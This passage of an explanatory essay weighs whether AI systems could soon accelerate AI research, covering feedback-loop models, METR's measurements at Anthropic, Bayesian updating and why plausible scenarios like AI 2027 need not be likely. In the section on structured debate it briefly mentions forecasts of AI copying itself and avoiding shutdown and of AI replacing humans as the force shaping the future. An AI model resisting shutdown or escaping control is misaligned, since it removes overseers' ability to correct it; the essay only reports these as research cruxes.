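The supply of chips would also grow, which strengthens the case for acceleration. In a working paper from April 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek developed a general model with several feedback loops. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, show that the strengths of the loops can add up. Acceleration fizzles out if the total is below 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the loops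 that run through revenue add 0.4, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates even though no single loop is strong enough to cause it.

Investment on this scale is already happening. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop, and they found little direct evidence of how strong the economic loops are. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors have funded most of their spending, so the economic loops could weaken quickly if investors lost confidence.

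### The case against

The most direct objection is that research needs computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. A million AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but spend most of their time waiting for the computing power to test them.

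Better algorithms may also depend on larger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated that training methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. Some new methods apparently help only at large scale. In an extreme version of this idea, once algorithms made full use of the available computing power, AI researchers could keep inventing methods, but capabilities would not improve until someone built more data centres.

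Eth and Davidson have several replies. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing the research could check an experiment for mistakes before starting it, and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also work on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for a finished model.

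A related objection is that training each new model takes months. A similar reply is that if training became 30 times more efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish three times sooner and the rest to train a model ten times larger.

These replies show that a shortage of chips need not stop progress, but they do not show how much it would slow progress down. Eth and Davidson halved their estimate of r because of the shortage, based on judgement rather than measurement. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, had earlier tried to measure how easily extra researchers could make up for a lack of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

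Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Economists have found that steady progress takes more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. This is strong evidence that β is greater than zero, but acceleration only requires β to be smaller than λ. For computer chips, for example, Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing halved about five to seven times for each doubling of total research spending. That estimate may be too high, but it shows that returns can diminish and still be large. The objection would be decisive only if someone showed that AI research was getting harder more quickly than AI was getting better at it.

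AI research may be getting harder faster for AI systems than for people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several prominent researchers have noticed that agents mostly find the easy improvements, like a robot that can reach only the lower branches and so picks many apples on its first day but far fewer on its tenth. The reply is that each new model can find harder improvements than the last. How much harder is an empirical question, and it matters more than how many improvements the current model has found.

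Sceptics also doubt that AI will learn the judgement, or "taste", that good researchers use to choose their next experiment. Anthropic tested this by comparing Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that models from 2025 did better than the humans about 50% of the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This is some evidence against the Amdahl's law argument, because choosing experiments is a task that people might have kept. But picking the better of two next steps is much easier than planning a research programme.

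Finally, AI could become excellent at AI research without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. Companies can train AI quickly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster. An AI that managed a hospital ward would need to learn from work that is slower and harder to judge. Toner and colleagues report that some participants at the CSET workshop thought it obvious that AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things, while others thought that each new field would require its own expensive collection of real-world data. A narrow acceleration could still become broad, for example if AI researchers found a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples.

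### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the software loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on that scale.

They assumed that the efficiency of AI software and the effort put into improving it have both tripled each year, which puts the return to research (the same quantity as r) at 1. On their figures, tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must roughly triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

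Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with reports from Anthropic's staff. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below the 15% threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated their gains. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough but seemed to be getting stronger.

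The conclusion is fragile. By one estimate they list, AI software has become ten times more efficient each year, not three times. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research computing power used by AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

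In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They considered several bottlenecks that might end an acceleration early, but found no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold using a reproduction number, like the average number of people each infected person infects in an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later models. According to the paper, AI development could pass this point before anyone saw progress speed up, because the effect takes several generations of models to build up. Progress can also be rapid below 1 if companies keep adding people and chips. A measured speed-up is therefore only indirect evidence about whether the number is above 1.

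### Measurements at Anthropic

The most detailed measurements of a speed-up come from Anthropic. Its safety policy sets a threshold that Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point.

METR's November report suggested that Anthropic was at least close, since its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

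The estimate depends on how METR analysed the test scores. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that different methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make some of the later acceleration an illusion, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

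The estimate also depends on METR's scores for three unreleased models, which made the acceleration much clearer. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added in his reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

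In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because one person's productivity is different from a company's. Under Amdahl's law, if AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.8 times faster. So even if the employees were right about their own work, the company might progress no more than twice as fast.

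METR's figure could be wrong in either direction. The test scores mostly measure tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved at real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent this over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had little confidence in that conclusion. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that publishing the evidence might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

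The speed-up was larger than some well-informed people had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to thezvi. In a small METR survey published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that progress, measured by the growth of effective computing power, would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR's central estimate is below threefold and uses a different measure, but its upper range reaches threefold three years before 2029.

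Even so, a doubled pace does not prove that λ exceeds β. Useful assistants would raise research effort, and so the growth rate, even if the software loop were too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing during the period. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but nobody has observed what happens when AI improves AI on a fixed number of chips, which is the case that Eth and Davidson analysed. One year of data is not enough to distinguish a temporary rise in growth from a lasting acceleration, though several more years might be.

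Anthropic's position changed soon after METR's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told prospective investors that it had determined that the threshold was met.

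*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible. The first was about a single model. The second was based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The company did not claim that its research could run without people. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI systems still could not create their own successors but might soon be able to.

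## Why new evidence has not settled it

In July 2025, CSET held a day-and-a-half, closed-door workshop on automated AI research for leading AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters with very different expectations. One of its main findings was that new data might not bring their views closer together. The report by Toner and colleagues lists Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, on its title page. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people in every field, or slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas.

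People in both groups could argue that evidence against them was temporary. In 2025, for example, leading AI models struggled to operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer, and predict that the models would quickly catch up once that software improved.

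The growing share of research tasks that AI can do is equally ambiguous evidence. People who expect fast progress think each newly automated task speeds up the automation of the next. Sceptics can reply that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the difficult ones sooner. If no serious bottleneck has appeared yet, there may be none, or AI may not have reached it.

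Commentators disagreed again in November 2026. The blogger thezvi wrote that the doubled pace METR had found at Anthropic put events several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He added that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. Also that month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that events were falling further behind such forecasts. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on real work inside those companies. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's earlier figures implied.

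The two writers were partly looking at different things. METR based its estimate on Anthropic's test scores, whereas Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had published less detail than OpenAI. Test scores could well rise twice as fast at one company while AI's performance on real work improves slowly at another. But full access to the data would not remove the ambiguity. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

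According to thezvi, METR's report led many people to move towards earlier dates, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He changed his own view only slightly, because he had already expected something like it.

### How far evidence should move people

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a person's credence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

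new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose Leila thinks there is an 80% chance that AI research will soon accelerate sharply, and Victor thinks there is a 20% chance. Leila's odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and Victor's are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A new model then passes a hard programming test. They agree that this had a 60% chance of happening if an acceleration is coming and a 50% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 60/50 = 1.2. Multiplying by this ratio raises Leila's odds to 4.8, a probability of 83%, and Victor's to 0.3, or 23%, so they are still about 60 percentage points apart.

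Stronger evidence would bring them closer. If the result were ten times as likely with an acceleration on the way as without one, Leila would move to 98% and Victor to 71%. Weak evidence can also add up, but Victor would need sixteen independent results, each only 1.2 times as likely with an acceleration on the way, to get above 80%. Test results are rarely independent, and two programming tests that measure nearly the same skill provide little more evidence than one.

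So far, Leila and Victor have agreed about what the evidence means. Now suppose they are back at 80% and 20%, and a company announces that AI writes nearly all of its code while people still choose the experiments. Leila thinks writing code was the main obstacle, so she reads the news as 1.5 to 1 in favour of an acceleration. Victor thinks that AI about to take over research would be choosing experiments by now, so he reads it as 1.5 to 1 against. Leila's credence rises to 86% and Victor's falls to 14%. The announcement moves them further apart, even though both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

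### When it is reasonable to explain evidence away

Leila and Victor each interpreted the announcement using an extra assumption about how AI research works. Scientists routinely do the same, because few theories predict the result of an experiment by themselves. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* comes from a project to test rival theories of consciousness against each other. It notes that when an experiment does not test a theory directly, the theory's supporters may need additional assumptions to derive a prediction, and can then have little confidence in that prediction.

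An extra assumption is reasonable if people state it before they see the result and if it could turn out to be false. The claim that poor software explains AI's trouble with computers can meet both conditions, because it implies that performance will jump when the software improves. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that models could handle tasks of similar length in mathematics and programming, but that the tasks they could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by sight. If most of that gap remained after the software improved, poor software would no longer be a good explanation.

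The sceptics' assumption that AI is mainly automating easily checked work can also be tested. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest tests of publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the tasks required judgement. When models designed new ways to evaluate AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

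Sceptics predicted this, so the results count in their favour, but probably only modestly, because many people who expect fast progress also think AI will master programming before judgement. Either side could protect its view from refutation. Sceptics would be doing so if models passed these tests next year and they then said that designing evaluations had always been easy, as would people who expect fast progress if they blamed the software however good it became.

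It also helps to ask what the opposite result would have meant. Suppose Leila thinks the next model has an even chance of being good at planning research. If success would raise her credence from 80% to 86%, failure must lower it to 74%, because the two must average 80%. If she would stay at 80% after a failure, she cannot count a success as evidence either.

### What separates the two sides

Disagreements about AI risk seem to come mostly from beliefs about causes and about the future. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They used several AI models to break each guest's arguments into premises and sort these into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causes and values. They then used the models to compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and identify "root" disagreements,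 those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

In about 7,500 pairs of conflicting arguments on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, an average of 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts and 11% about values. Only 19% were about current facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Values mattered much more in the debate about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about what counts as a real human relationship.

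Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the risks are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Their disagreement is typical of the wider debate. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage if one went wrong.

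The study drew on podcast guests, who are not a representative sample of experts and whose statements in an interview may differ from their real reasons. It also dealt with AI's risks rather than the speed of progress, although LeCun and Yampolskiy differed on speed, among other things. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements.

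Koçak and colleagues are fairly optimistic that forecasts will converge as evidence comes in, and that research can narrow disagreements about causes. The workshop's finding suggests this will be harder than it sounds. Leila and Victor read the same announcement in opposite ways because they disagree about what causes AI research to speed up.

Some of these beliefs about causes come from a person's view of history. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, with "skeptics", who do not. They argue that the two camps differ less over technical matters than over questions that science cannot settle:

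- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people would recognise it
- how far into the future anyone can sensibly predict technology
- whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them back

Experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same data, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have in a long dispute. Much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book on accelerating technology came from Modis's research. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in which each technology eventually levels off but a new one takes over. Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so both curves can fit the same data. METR has the same problem with its own trend. If it fitted an S-curve to the data so far, tiny differences in the data would produce very different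 predictions of where growth would stop.

Both ways of extrapolating have failed before. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and estimated that it would level off at about 72% of the population. Internet use in the United States has since reached about 92%.

Fisher and Severini think that transformationalists have much more to prove, because they must defend an answer to all three questions. This is a strong criticism of Kurzweil, who treats accelerating progress as a law that has held since the beginning of the universe. It is weaker against the argument for an intelligence explosion, which only requires that, for a few years, AI's research ability grows faster than research gets harder. People who predict that progress will level off also need evidence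 for their forecast.

### Eight weeks of structured debate

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried longer discussion as a possible way to resolve the disagreement. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, on the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven concerned experts. The concerned experts were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways of doing good.

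Participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and debating online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned expert 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many who changed their estimates said the project's arguments were not the reason. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement.

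The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned expert by only 1.2 points, or about 5%. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes.

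The groups differed much more about the longer term. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

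The institute deliberately recruited people who strongly disagreed, so the lack of a single question that could reconcile them is not surprising. If they had known of one, they would probably have disagreed less to begin with. The project also dates from 2023, and it was about whether AI will kill everyone, which people can disagree about even if they agree on how fast AI will improve. Still, it shows that effort and goodwill may not be enough to resolve a disagreement. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that people partly take their views from those they trust.

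Adversarial collaborations often end this way in other fields too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory, but many had come to understand the problem better.

### AI is outgrowing the tests

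Better measurements could make the evidence less ambiguous, but AI has been improving faster than researchers can build new tests. Once the best systems pass nearly all of a test, it is saturated, and a stronger system cannot score much higher.

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI system is expected to complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then gives an AI system several attempts at each task and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

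GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon does not mean that AI has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it can work alone for two hours.

The estimates get less reliable as the tasks get longer. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, a model that solved about half of them could plausibly have a true success rate on such tasks of anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

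In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) said that none of its tasks took more than 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone often made the estimates uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. Fitting a different but equally reasonable curve could lower a recent model's 50% horizon by up to 35%, or double its 80% horizon. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The best models had reached about that level, so the chart could no longer show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

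Even the reliable part of the chart is hard to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a steady doubling on METR's chart does not mean that underlying ability is improving at a steady rate.

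METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the overall quality of its work. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which should help, but they also concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

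### What would tell the two views apart

The most useful observations are those that would be much more likely if one view were right than if the other were. The table lists some things to watch, most of which come from the CSET workshop. The expected results are inferences from each side's arguments, and neither side has formally committed to them.

| What to watch | If AI research is about to accelerate | If bottlenecks will keep progress gradual |
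|---|---|---|
| Research work that is hard to check, such as designing evaluations | AI catches up with experts soon after mastering programming | AI stays far behind experts, even as its scores on other tests keep rising |
| The length of real tasks that AI completes inside AI companies | It grows about as fast as time horizons on tests, perhaps after a delay | It falls further and further behind |
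| Software progress at a company whose computing power has stopped growing | It continues at the same pace or speeds up | It slows down as researchers wait for experiments |
| What human researchers do all day | They hand over whole projects and have less and less to do | They keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do |

Measuring progress with a fixed amount of computing power would be the most direct test of whether AI can accelerate its own development, but no leading company is likely to stop buying chips to run it. Data on real tasks is easier to get, and Naam's figures currently favour the sceptics. But they cover only a few months, and a delay of a year or two would be consistent with both views.

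Toner and colleagues also suggest watching how quickly AI moves up a ladder of research skills, from engineering, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to setting the direction of a whole research programme. The time between steps could help predict when AI will reach the top.

Leila and Victor could get more out of any of these tests by agreeing on the likelihoods in advance. Suppose they agree on a 70% chance that METR's staff will find most AI-designed evaluations useful by the end of 2028 if an acceleration is coming, and a 7% chance if it is not. If the staff do find them useful by then, Leila's probability of an acceleration rises from 80% to 98% and Victor's from 20% to 71%. If they do not, the likelihood ratio is 30/93, or about 0.32, and the probabilities fall from the same starting points to 56% and 7%. Leila would no longer be confident, and neither could reinterpret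 the result afterwards without breaking the agreement.

The clearest evidence might arrive too late to help much. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no tests for the top two steps of the ladder, and they warned that those steps might show little sign of progress until shortly before AI could do all of the research. Hiring figures could lag too, because companies might stop relying on their researchers well before they stopped employing them. AI companies own most of the relevant data and mostly decide for themselves what to publish.

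## Why a plausible scenario need not be likely

While the evidence is ambiguous, many people form a view of rapid AI progress by reading a story about it and asking whether each step makes sense. A careful reader could find every step of *AI 2027* believable and still be right to think the whole story probably won't happen. She could also be right to take rapid progress seriously even if she rejects that story.

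### Possible, plausible, probable and most likely

An event is possible if nothing rules it out. It is plausible if someone can also explain coherently how it would happen in a way that fits the known facts. It is probable if it is more likely than not. The most likely outcome is the one with the highest probability among those considered, and that probability can be low.

It is possible that every leading AI company will shut down next Tuesday, each for its own reasons, but it is not plausible, because nobody could give an explanation for all the shutdowns that fits the facts about the companies.

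A war could plausibly cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan next year, because China claims the island, and factories there make most of the world's most advanced chips. Someone can accept both facts and still put the chance of such a war at 3%.

Suppose the favourite in a twelve-horse race has a 20% chance of winning and no other horse has more than 12%. The favourite is more likely to win than any other horse, but it will probably lose.

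Scenario planners treat plausibility as a separate standard from probability. Companies and governments use scenario planning to prepare for several futures when they cannot calculate the odds. Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin compared the two standards in *Plausibility and Probability in Scenario Planning* (2014). To assign a probability, a planner needs some basis for the number, such as a record of similar cases. A plausible scenario only has to be credible enough for people to think through what they would do if it happened. An oil company might plan for a sudden collapse in demand that it considers less than 10% likely. Plausibility is also an imperfect standard because people tend to find familiar futures plausible, and Ramírez and Selin argued that a scenario can be useful because it makes people uncomfortable.

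Many readers hear "plausible" as a rough probability anyway, and they differ widely over which one. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, described a similar problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

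Kent proposed giving such words fixed meanings. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%. "Possible" would cover everything between impossibility and certainty, so it could not serve as an estimate. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* recommended Kent's approach to the *AI 2027* team.

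### The cost of each extra step

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second if the first has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. No probability is greater than 1, so the result can never be higher than the probability of the first claim alone. This is the conjunction rule. For example, the claim that AI will do most AI research by 2030 must be at least as probable as the claim that this will happen after Chinese spies have stolen an American model.

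A scenario with many steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has an 85% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. Someone who read the scenario one step at a time would rightly expect each step to follow from the last, and would never find a point where it became hard to believe.

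The probability of the whole scenario depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. If each of the ten steps has a 95% chance, the scenario has a 60% chance, but at 70% per step it has only a 3% chance. Few people can tell whether their confidence in a claim about AI in 2029 is nearer 85% or 95%, so two people who differ only slightly about each step can disagree widely about how likely the scenario is.

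### Why detail makes a story convincing

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often break the conjunction rule. In their best-known experiment, they described an imaginary woman called Linda who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

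Some of these students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first answer to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement. The error became less common, but 57% still made it.

Another of their experiments is closer to the debate about AI. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's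 was 0.47%, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody knowingly ranked the longer story above the shorter one, and nobody could have misread one version by contrasting it with the other. But the estimates could not both be right, because every future with both an invasion and a suspension includes a suspension.

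The invasion probably made the difference by supplying a cause. Forecasters who read only about a suspension had to think of a reason for it, and if none came to mind, the suspension seemed very unlikely. With the invasion added, it seemed an obvious consequence. People tend to judge a story by how well its parts fit together, and a good causal detail improves the fit. But the detail is also one more thing that has to happen, so it makes the whole story less probable.

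It is not clear which group was further from the truth. The second group may have overestimated how likely the detailed story was, or the first group may have underestimated the short one because they forgot about Poland. If they forgot, reading the detailed version would have given them a good reason to raise their estimate of a suspension. Similarly, someone who learns of a new route to rapid AI progress from a scenario can reasonably become more confident in rapid progress, but cannot reasonably consider the scenario more likely than rapid progress itself.

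People make this error less often when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a health survey of men in British Columbia. When they asked for percentages, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. When they asked how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only 25% made the error. A reader of an AI scenario can do the same by imagining 100 ways the next five years could go, counting those in which AI takes over AI research, and then counting how many of those also include the theft, the whistleblower and the arms race.

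### How the best-known scenario came together

Lifland wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over. Along the way, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how events might unfold, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

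Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. On the most important points, such as the timing and how involved governments would get, they tried to choose what they thought most likely. They also had to fill in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. For instance, nobody can say what goals a superhuman AI would have, but the team had to choose specific ones. Lifland recalled that they gave their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

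In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested thinking of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance that AI would progress at least that fast. If AI that advanced this fast had a 15% chance of having the goals described, the chance of both would be about 3%, before counting the theft, the whistleblower or the vote on whether to slow down.

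### Why the title says 2027

The year in the title was the team's mode, the single year in which they thought AGI was most likely to arrive. It was not their median, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

Suppose Nadia gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 9% in 2030. She spreads the remaining 50% over later years, with no more than 8% in any of them. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2030, and she gives AGI only a 19% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it hasn't arrived by 2029, she will not have been wrong in any important way.

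The team's real forecasts had a similar shape. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team started writing. It moved to 2028 shortly before publication, but 2027 was still his most likely year, and moving the whole story would have taken a lot of work. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noted that forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold at the time also peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031.

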